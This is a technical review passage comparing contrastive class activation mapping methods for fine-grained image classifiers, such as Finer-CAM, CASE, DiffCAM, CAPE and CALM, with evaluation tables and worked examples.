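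The table compares Grad-CAM with Finer-CAM for linear classifiers on CLIP's image encoder. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence in the target class as pixels are masked in order from brightest to dimmest on the map, so lower is better. The localisation score is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside a box around the object.

| Score | Birds-525 | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Cars |
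|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, 5% masked | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| Relative drop, 10% masked | 0.245 → 0.260 | 0.113 → 0.121 | 0.067 → 0.071 |
| Deletion | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.024 → 0.024 |
| Localisation | – | 0.582 → 0.629 | 0.561 → 0.565 |

The gains in relative drop are small but consistent. On Birds-525, masking 5 percent of the pixels narrows the gap between the two classes by 19.2 percentage points instead of 17.4. Zhang and colleagues also applied the comparison to LayerCAM and ScoreCAM, two more image collections and a second image encoder, DINOv2. At 5 percent masking, the score rose in 29 of 30 cases. It fell only for ScoreCAM on Birds-525 with DINOv2, from 0.042 to 0.036.

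However, the relative drop favours Finer-CAM because it measures how far masking reduces a class's lead over a rival, and Finer-CAM is designed to find the cells that produce such a lead. The next table shows how much the gain on Birds-525 depends on using the same rival for both the map and the score.

| Rival used for the map | Relative drop, 5% masked | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.174 | 0.079 |
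| Network's second guess | 0.198 | 0.079 |
| Third guess | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| Fourth guess | 0.174 | 0.081 |
| Three similar classes, averaged | 0.192 | 0.076 |

Comparing against the fourth guess brings no gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second guess amounts to "direct optimization" of the score. The other maps may still be right, since a different rival should lead to different pixels. In a photograph of a bird with a yellow neck and chest, Grad-CAM highlighted those parts, while comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back. A fairer test would measure each map's relative drop against the rival used to draw it.

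The deletion scores show no clear benefit. The score of 0.076 on Birds-525 looks like a slight improvement, but the supplement gives 0.080 for what appears to be the same setting, which is slightly worse than Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion is the wrong measure because it doesn't account for the rival class and continues long after the small distinguishing details are gone.

The localisation score favours maps that concentrate their brightness on a few pixels, as contrastive maps tend to do, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) decline to use it in *DiffCAM* for that reason. Some of the gain may still be real, because subtraction also removes background that supports both classes. In one CUB photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted part of a beach and Finer-CAM did not.

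The relative drop was highest at $g = 0.8$ and slightly lower at full strength, even though the full difference determines the ratio of the probabilities. The best strength for this test is not necessarily the best for explaining the original prediction, because the formula divides the logit difference among grid cells, while the test masks pixels, which changes the feature maps.

### How well CASE keeps to what the network uses

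Williamson and colleagues tested CASE by masking the brightest 5 percent of pixels and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. This is an ordinary confidence drop, which does not measure the effect on the rival class. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.19 | 11.31 | 13.60 | 13.28 |
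| Grad-CAM++ | 18.72 | 12.44 | 13.95 | 10.20 |
| AblationCAM | 16.96 | 11.40 | 13.39 | 13.54 |
| LayerCAM | 16.86 | 12.48 | 14.05 | 15.39 |
| ScoreCAM | 20.59 | 12.48 | 13.49 | 14.73 |
| CASE | 20.52 | 11.63 | 14.11 | 13.17 |

CASE did significantly better than AblationCAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt, and there were no statistically significant differences on DenseNet or ResNet. On VGG, it lost to LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but the results show an average drop of 13.17 points for CASE and 10.20 for Grad-CAM++, so CASE won that comparison. After a strict correction for 20 comparisons, only CASE's win over Grad-CAM++ and its loss to LayerCAM, both on VGG, would remain significant.

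On this measure, CASE is about as good as the older methods. Williamson and colleagues explain its losses by noting that removing the regions that separate a class from its rivals does not always lower confidence the most. Masking a feature that two classes share can lower both logits equally. The ratio of their probabilities then stays the same, but both lose probability to the remaining classes, so the target's confidence still falls.

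CASE also passed the overlap test on every network, but this follows partly from its construction. The full differences $M_c - M_d$ and $M_d - M_c$ are exact opposites, so after clipping they never share a bright cell. CASE has a weaker form of this property. If each of two classes is the other's only rival, projection reverses the sign of the cosine between their weight vectors, from 0.60 to −0.60 in the bird example. The effect would be weaker in the tests, which used three rivals per class that may not have included the network's second guess for a given image. Even so, low overlap between contrastive maps is not independent evidence that they explain the network well.

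Changing the number of rival classes from one to three, five or ten made little difference to CASE's overlap or confidence drop. The rival has a strong effect in Finer-CAM, but neither overlap nor confidence drop measures the gap to a particular rival.

### Grouping the rivals first

When a photograph contains several objects, the network's top two classes may refer to different objects. For one image, a ResNet-50 ranked cello first, followed by acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. Cello and violin are candidate labels for an instrument on the right, and the other three are candidate labels for one on the left. Mapping the difference between "cello" and "acoustic guitar" therefore mostly shows where the two instruments are.

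Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, therefore group the classes before comparing them. They run the network on its training images, list the top classes for each image, and cluster classes that often appear in the same lists. The first stage maps the parts of a new photograph that support each cluster over the others. The second stage compares the classes within a cluster, using only the area found in the first. It highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body for the cello and the middle of the strings for the violin.

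The clusters reflect the network's behaviour more than any taxonomy. "Screwdriver" and "syringe" are far apart in WordNet but close in the clustering, and their Grad-CAM maps on one photograph were almost the same. The contrastive maps highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe". Another cluster grouped computer mouse and keyboard, which look nothing alike but often appear in the same picture.

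Xie and colleagues subtract heatmaps rather than channel weights, so their method also works with explanations that have no channel weights. However, it can cause the errors described above when the heatmaps have already been clipped or rescaled. They tested it on 10,000 ImageNet images with a score that multiplies the target's probability by one minus the total probability of its rivals in the cluster. Deleting the brightest pixels of a good contrastive map should make this product fall quickly. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the penalised drop in the product was 0.068 for ordinary maps, 0.070 when each class was compared with all the other top classes, and 0.082 with the two-stage method. As with Finer-CAM, the score measures what the method is designed to achieve.

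They also tested whether the maps help people. Participants saw a photograph with two heatmaps and matched the heatmaps to two class labels. The 60 participants, all postgraduate students with machine learning experience, were divided among three methods. Accuracy was 45 percent with ordinary maps and 83 percent with two-stage maps, while guessing would give 50 percent. The result is encouraging, but participants could match the maps from their own knowledge of the objects, without learning anything about the network. In one pair, for example, a heatmap marked the red cross on an ambulance. The study also used maps from RISE, which masks random parts of the image, so it doesn't directly test class activation maps.

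### Gradients of a loss

Prabhushankar and colleagues get their contrast from the loss function used in training. They calculate the loss the network would have if Q were the correct label, and use its gradients as Grad-CAM's channel weights. For the usual loss, $-\log P_Q$, and a linear last layer, the weights are proportional to

$$\sum_d P_d\, w_d - w_Q$$

If the network is nearly certain of class P, the sum is close to $w_P$ and the result is close to the full difference $w_P - w_Q$. In the bird example, the result is exactly 0.95 times that difference. Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the result, because the probabilities add up to one.

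The results are mainly pictures, without scores. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, Prabhushankar and colleagues computed maps against all 999 other ImageNet classes. Most of these classes, such as "golf ball" and "minibus", gave much the same map, highlighting the dog's face. The map against "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout specifically. An unrelated class presumably gets little support from the dog's face, so subtracting that support leaves the evidence for "bull mastiff" there almost intact.

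### Comparing with photographs of the rival

DiffCAM takes its contrast from images. Li, Zhao and colleagues choose a set of reference photographs, such as images of the rival class, and pool the feature maps of each into one list of channel activities. If $h$ is that list for the image to be explained and $\mu$ is the average over the references, the channel weights are

$$w = S^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

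where $S$ measures how the channels vary and vary together among the references. A channel gets a large weight if its activity in the image lies far outside the usual range of the references. To keep the inverse stable, they add a small number to the diagonal of $S$.

DiffCAM's formula doesn't use class weights, so it also works for networks without a classifier, but it can highlight differences that the classifier ignores. For example, if the references show species Q on bare rock, the leaf channel is active in the photograph of P but not in the references. DiffCAM could then highlight the leaves, even though the leaf channel has a weight of 0 for both classes.

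Li, Zhao and colleagues tested DiffCAM on pairs of bird species, using body parts that people had annotated. The correct answer for each pair was the set of parts on which the two species differ. For similar species, DiffCAM had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.17, slightly above the 0.60 and 0.16 of GALORE, an earlier method that combines heatmaps. For randomly chosen species, DiffCAM's precision was 0.83. Part of that gap is expected because similar species differ in fewer parts, so even an arbitrary highlight would be right less often. Unlike the confidence scores, the annotations don't depend on the network or the method, but a network may separate two species by a part that people overlooked.

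*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes Finer-CAM and DiffCAM as part of a shift from explaining one class score to making comparisons. It also finds that methods in this field are often tested under different protocols, so many of their scores can't be compared. The same problem applies here, since none of the studies above compares Finer-CAM, CASE and DiffCAM on the same images.

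### What a clear difference map proves about the overlap

Finer-CAM's map of the Blue Grosbeak highlights the wing, using the same feature maps and class weights as the near-identical ordinary maps. The difference must therefore already have been in the raw maps. For this pair, that is evidence against the argument that class activation mapping can't tell the two classes apart, and it supports Zhang and colleagues' view that ordinary maps show something other than the difference between the classes.

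A clear difference map doesn't show how much the original maps had in common. The three versions of the bird classifier have the same full difference, but the cosine between their ordinary maps ranges from −1 to 0.90. The rescaled map also doesn't show whether the difference is large. The ImageNet classes "missile" and "projectile" show the same kind of object, but training is unlikely to give them exactly the same weights, so rescaling would turn even a meaningless difference between them into a bright patch. Printing the logit difference beside the map would warn readers when the difference is small.

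A blank area in the difference map also does not prove that the two classes share a feature there. If class S, which uses only the outline channel, had a weight of 2 for it, its map would equal that of class R, which uses only the plumage channel. Their difference would be blank everywhere, although the classes have no channel in common. Finding out what cancelled requires splitting the difference into the contributions of individual channels or groups of channels.

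Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do this with groups of channels. From the activity of a ResNet-50 on beagle images, they extracted ten recurring patterns across the channels, which they call concepts. If only a linear layer follows, a concept with direction $v_i$ and strength $u_i$ contributes

$$u_i\, w_c^\top v_i - u_i\, w_d^\top v_i$$

to the difference between the logits of $c$ and $d$. Reporting the two terms separately shows whether a small total comes from two large effects that cancel or from a concept that matters to neither class.

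For the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses, several concepts strongly raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference between the two. For the beagle and the Rhodesian ridgeback, which it confuses less often, more concepts raised the beagle's logit while hardly affecting the ridgeback's. This is the most direct evidence so far that many of the same concepts raise the logits of lookalike classes, though it comes from one network and two detailed comparisons. The concepts come only from beagle images, so they may miss features typical of foxhounds.

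Visser and colleagues then removed the two concepts that contributed most to the difference between beagle and foxhound. This changed the gap between the two breeds, as intended, but also how strongly the network favoured dogs over everything else. Even the concepts that best separated the breeds therefore contained evidence for dogs in general.

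## Contrasting one class with all the others

Finer-CAM and CASE compare a class with a few chosen other classes, and choosing different ones can change the map. Softmax probabilities remove the need to choose, because each one depends on the logits of all the classes. Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from the gradient of a class's logit. Using the gradient of the class's softmax probability instead produces a map that contrasts the class with all the others.

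### The gradient of a probability

For a target class $t$ and any other class $s$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial S_t} = P_t(1-P_t), \qquad \frac{\partial P_t}{\partial S_s} = -P_t P_s$$

Raising the target's logit raises its probability, and raising any other logit lowers it. A change in one cell of a feature map can affect all the logits at once, so the chain rule adds up the effects:

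$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = P_t(1-P_t)\left[\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial f_k(x,y)} - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\right], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_t}$$

The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-P_t$, so the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to one. The expression in brackets is therefore the target class's gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, where the most probable classes get the largest weights.

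In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the map before clipping is, apart from a constant factor,

$$P_t(1-P_t)\Big[M_t(x,y) - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s M_s(x,y)\Big]$$

A pattern added to every class's map is also added to their average, so it cancels when the average is subtracted from the target's map. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) writes this contrast map as a weighted sum of difference maps, $P_t \sum_{s \neq t} P_s (M_t - M_s)$, where each difference subtracts the other class's map at full strength.

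Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw hardly any change in Grad-CAM's maps. The gradient of $\log P_t$ is the gradient of $P_t$ divided by $P_t$, so the two differ only in scale, and rescaling the maps removes that difference. Prabhushankar and colleagues used the negative of this logarithm as their loss, so their map for "why not Q?" is the probability map of Q with its sign reversed.

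### Three ways to weigh the rivals

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) call the combination in the bracket the *weighted contrast* and compare it with two older contrasts. The *mean contrast* subtracts the plain average of all other classes. The *strongest-rival contrast* subtracts only the other class with the highest logit.

Suppose the four-cell bird example has a third class, L, with a weight of 1 for leaves and 0 for the other two channels. Its map is (0, 0, 0, 2) and its logit is 2. The softmax probabilities are 95.2 percent for P, 4.7 percent for Q and 0.05 percent for L. When P is the target, Q therefore gets 98.9 percent of the weight in the average and L gets 1.1 percent.

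| Contrast | Map of P | Map of Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4, 3.5, 0) | (2, 4, 0.5, 0) |
| Mean | (1, 2, 3.25, −1) | (1, 2, −1.25, −1) |
| Strongest rival | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −3, 0) |
| Weighted | (0.02, 0.04, 3.01, −0.02) | (0.00, 0.00, −3.00, 0.00) |

With the mean contrast, Q's map still peaks on the body, although blue plumage supports P just as much. The problem grows with the number of classes. In a network with 525 bird species, the mean contrast subtracts only 1/524 of the Grandala's map from the Blue Grosbeak's. If $\bar M$ is the average map over all $C$ classes, the mean contrast equals

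$$\frac{C}{C-1}\big(M_t - \bar M\big)$$

Contrasting one class with all the others changes the pattern of its map only by removing the shift common to all classes. If the network's class weights already average to zero, the result is the ordinary map.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) measured how much these contrasts change the Grad-CAM map, using 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks. They scaled every map to between 0 and 1 and computed its mean squared difference from the Grad-CAM map. For the mean contrast, the difference was below 0.001 on every network. On ResNet-50, it was 0.086 for the strongest-rival contrast and 0.066 for a third version, whose gradient is the weighted contrast. A contrast that hardly changes the map leaves the overlap between related classes in place, so closeness to Grad-CAM is a drawback for telling them apart, though Piland and colleagues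 count it as an advantage. Their result also suggests that the common shift has little effect on these maps, even in ConvNeXt, which people usually train with AdamW.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* introduced the mean contrast for layer-wise relevance propagation. The method spreads the target class's score evenly over all other classes, propagates it back to the pixels and subtracts the result from the target's heatmap. This separated the zebra from the elephant, which the original method did not do. Still, explanations for similar classes remain similar, according to the paper, as one would expect if a similar class gets no more weight than any other.

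The strongest-rival contrast has the opposite fault of comparing a class with only one other. The maps of the top two classes are exact opposites, so the second map adds no information. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the network's first choice was "groove-billed ani" and its third was "shiny cowbird". The bird's head supported both classes, but the cowbird more strongly. The weighted contrast showed this, while the strongest-rival map of the ani did not, because it left out the cowbird.

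### The albatross and the fulmar

Wang and Wang illustrate the weighted contrast with a photograph of a seabird. The network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221, and the Grad-CAM maps of both classes highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred every pixel with a negative value in a class's map, which should raise that class's probability or at least not lower it. The albatross's probability fell below 0.05 when they used its Grad-CAM map, but rose to 0.835 when they used its weighted contrast map.

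They repeated the test on five collections of closely related classes, with a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on each. They used only images on which the second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. The table shows this share for the whole image, after blurring everything except the regions that support the second class, and after blurring everything except the regions that count against it.

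| Images | Whole image | Supporting regions: Grad-CAM | Supporting regions: weighted | Opposing regions: Grad-CAM | Opposing regions: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

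On birds, the sign of the Grad-CAM map did not show which of the two species a region favoured. Keeping the supporting regions raised the second species' share to 0.406, and keeping the opposing regions raised it to 0.418. Blurring probably explains much of both increases, because hiding part of the bird should make the network's prediction less certain and move the share towards one half. That can't explain the weighted contrast's share of 0.776, which puts the second species well ahead of the first. Filling the removed areas with black or an average colour instead of blurring them gave similar results.

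### Repeating the experiments

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird test with their own code. They blurred the same number of pixels for both methods so neither could gain from larger positive areas. The second species' score rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast, close to the original figures.

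Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of the heatmaps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, and in all the examples they show, the negative areas of ordinary Grad-CAM were larger than the positive ones. Wang and Wang had reported the reverse. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two groups drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe how its maps were drawn. They also found an error in one equation, a step size three times the reported one in another experiment, and a wrong label on the seabird photograph. None of these problems affects the blurring results, but the published heatmaps are weaker evidence than the numerical results.

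Their main objection is that all the results are scored by the probability of a class, which should favor a map that explains the probability over one that explains the logit. This advantage is nearly unavoidable in another of Wang and Wang's experiments, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient, because the gradient of a probability is by definition the direction in which the probability rises fastest. In the repetition, the weighted and strongest-rival contrasts raised the probability, while the ordinary gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit.

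The objection has less force against the blurring test. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and blurring half a bird is a large change, so the weighted contrast could have failed. A different kind of test also provides some evidence. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM methods tend to perform better when they explain probabilities, while methods that trace or add up gradients at the pixels locate objects better when they explain logits. Wang and Wang make a similar distinction between explaining probabilities and explaining logits, and recommend choosing by purpose.

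### When the network is nearly certain

The factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ approaches zero as $P_t$ approaches 0 or 1. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The map of the logit highlighted the animal, but the map of the probability did not.

In exact arithmetic this shouldn't matter, because one factor applies to the whole map and rescaling removes it. Rounding is the likely culprit. Standard single-precision numbers can't distinguish $1 - 10^{-15}$ from 1, so the target's own term can vanish while tiny terms from its rivals survive, and rescaling then brightens a meaningless pattern. Explaining the log-odds avoids the problem:

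$$\log\frac{P_t}{1-P_t} = S_t - \log\sum_{s \neq t} e^{S_s}$$

The gradient of this quantity is the bracket without the shrinking factor, and a program can compute it directly from the logits. The third version that Piland and colleagues tested does this, apart from a constant.

Cai's remedy is to explain the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which gives the map

$$M_t + \sum_{s \neq t} P_s (M_t - M_s)$$

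In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, this map marked only the cat, while the logit's map also marked the dog. But this map is a poor choice for related classes, because the contrast fades as the network becomes certain, leaving the ordinary map and any common shift. In the bird example, the result for P is (2.00, 4.00, 3.64, 0.00), which again peaks on the body.

Eriksson and colleagues found a second weakness on images with one dominant class. They repeated the blurring test on images where the second species had a probability below 0.1. The top species had an average probability of 0.985 on the whole image. When they kept only its supporting regions, the average was 0.981 with Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. They explain that the second species was often hardly more likely than the third, so the subtracted maps tended to cancel, and the weighted contrast then behaves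 much like the mean contrast. The contrast still works in the bird example, where P has a probability of 95 percent, because Q has nearly all of the remainder.

### A softmax at every location

The maps so far explain an ordinary classifier. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, change the classifier so that its map adds up to a probability. An ordinary network pools first and applies the softmax to the totals. CAPE applies a softmax across the classes in every grid cell and then takes a weighted average over the cells:

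$$\hat P_c = \sum_{x,y} a(x,y)\, \frac{\exp M_c(x,y)}{\sum_d \exp M_d(x,y)}$$

The cell weights $a(x,y)$ add up to one. The class's probability is a sum over the cells, and the map consists of each cell's contribution to that sum.

The bird example shows how this affects shared features. CAPE assumes a network that averages over its cells, so with four cells the raw values must be four times as large to give the same logits. On the body, P and Q have equal values and L has none, so P and Q each get half. On the wing, P gets almost everything. If each cell has a weight of one quarter, the contributions are as follows.

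| | Head | Body | Wing | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

P's map now peaks on the wing, because two species share the body. If ten species had the same blue plumage, each would get a tenth of the body. Exact ties will be rare in practice, and the exponential turns a small difference into a large one. If P's original value on the body were 4.5 instead of 4, P would get 88 percent of that cell. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the sharp focus of CAPE's maps to this property of the exponential.

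The example also shows that the new classifier differs from the ordinary one, since it gives P a probability of 50 percent instead of 95. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train the new layer to imitate the ordinary classifier. When they fitted it to an already trained ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 82.1 percent on bird images and from 76.1 to 74.4 percent on ImageNet. The two layers also disagree on some images, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the original network.

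CAPE takes the cell weights from the average map over all classes, which has no effect on an ordinary softmax. Before retraining, switching from equal weights to these left accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 74.01 percent. This would be expected if the original network's average map was almost flat, and it agrees with the small effect of the mean contrast. On birds, the same switch raised accuracy from 79.0 to 80.6 percent, so the average map was probably not flat there.

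In the paper's main illustration, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the ordinary displayed maps for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" highlight much the same places. CAPE gives the husky 12.8 percent and the malamute 10.9 percent, and the cell-by-cell differences between the two classes add up to this 1.9-point gap, apart from rounding. The difference in a single cell is as large as 2.3 points towards the husky or 1.9 towards the malamute, so the overall gap is small because much larger contributions in opposite directions largely cancel.

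To measure overlap, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the cells above 20 percent of each map's maximum and computed the intersection over union for the network's top two classes. The table gives the average in percent for a ResNet-50. The last row shows a variant of CAPE, and the last column covers a two-class task, recognising leukaemia from images of single blood cells.

| Map | Birds | ImageNet | Blood cells |
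|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 75.9 | 84.4 | 0.1 |
| CAPE | 13.4 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| μ-CAPE | 66.6 | 70.3 | 0.6 |

These figures measure the size of the overlap, which Williamson and colleagues only tested against a cut-off. However, the low threshold favours large regions, which raise the scores. Ordinary class activation maps overlap less on birds than on ImageNet, even though all the birds are related. This may be because the bird maps have a finer grid, with 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. The near-zero overlap on blood cells is expected, because the maps of a two-class network tend to be opposites.

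The paper also reports an overlap of 100 percent for Grad-CAM on both birds and ImageNet, which is a reason for caution. Grad-CAM and CAM should produce the same map on a ResNet-50, so at least one of their overlap measurements must involve a different procedure or a mistake.

CAPE did worse than ordinary maps on a common test that keeps only the highlighted parts of a photograph and measures how much the network's confidence drops. On ImageNet the drop was 17.5 percent for CAPE and 12.6 percent for CAM. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that CAPE leaves out features the classes share, such as a dog's torso, which the network also relies on. They therefore added μ-CAPE, which uses the values before the softmax and plots $M_c + \bar M$, clipped at zero. This reduced the drop to 12.7 percent, but much of the overlap returned and the map no longer adds up to the probability. Maps score better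 on this kind of test when they include shared features, so a method can score well without helping to tell two breeds apart.

### Comparing values across classes

Chowdhury and colleagues justify CAPE by arguing that the values of class activation maps can't be compared between classes. This is true of displayed maps, because each has its own scale. Chowdhury and colleagues note that dividing all maps by one shared maximum would make the values comparable again, but object that they would still only be relative.

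Raw maps are already on a common scale, and the differences between two of them add up to the gap between the two classes' logits. In the husky photograph, the ordinary classifier gave the two breeds probabilities of 36.9 and 14.7 percent, a ratio of 2.5, so the two raw maps must differ by $\log 2.5 = 0.92$ in total, apart from any bias. Subtracting one map from the other shows how much each cell contributes to that 0.92. This requires no new training and explains the original classifier.

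The paper is right that the raw maps can't assign a number of percentage points to each cell, because the effect of one cell on a probability depends on all the others. With only P and Q as classes, the wing's lead of 3 for P raises P's probability from 50 to 95 percent if the rest of the bird favours neither species. If the rest already gives P a lead of 3, the wing raises it only from 95 to 99.8 percent.

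CAPE's percentages also have a drawback, because they can give every class credit for a cell that favours none of them. Setpal and Liu prove that a cell has no influence on an ordinary classifier's prediction if all classes have the same value there, but CAPE would divide that cell's weight equally among the classes.

### Merging the maps of related classes

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, had earlier built a classifier on a similar principle. CALM treats the location of the decisive cue as an unknown, $z$, and adds up over all the places where it could be:

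$$p(c \mid \text{image}) = \sum_z p(c \mid \text{image}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{image})$$

At each location, the map of a class shows the product of two factors. The first is a softmax across classes at that location, as in CAPE. The second is the probability that the cue is there, which a separate branch of the network learns.

The CALM team tested this on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three annotated body parts, checking whether the difference between the two species' maps marked those parts. The average precision was 34.3 percent for CALM and 29.6 percent for ordinary maps. The comparison is unfair to the ordinary maps because each was scaled separately before the subtraction, which can create false differences. A second version of CALM, trained with a different procedure, scored only 27.3 percent. The higher-scoring version reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5 to 70.4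 percent.

A map that concentrates on distinguishing marks outlines the whole bird poorly. To cover it, the team added up the maps of all 200 species. The CAPE table above shows why this can work. The contributions of P and Q add up to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which covers the head, body and wing evenly. The plumage is no longer divided between the two species, and the sum shows where the network finds evidence for either of them. The supplement to *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* gives another reason, that the maps of different species tend to highlight different parts of the bird.

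For ImageNet, the team used WordNet to choose by hand families of classes whose members share a body plan or construction. The largest family contains 116 kinds of dog and other canines. In a photograph of an Afghan hound, the map for that breed covered part of the dog, while the sum of the maps over the family covered all of it. The sum over all 1,000 classes also covered the surroundings.

On the bird images, merging raised CALM's score for locating the object from 52.5 to 65.4 percent. It raised the score of ordinary class activation maps only from 61.1 to 63.4 percent, and on ImageNet it lowered their score from 62.4 to 60.6 percent. The ordinary maps' small gain on birds is expected if the maps for different species already cover much the same parts.
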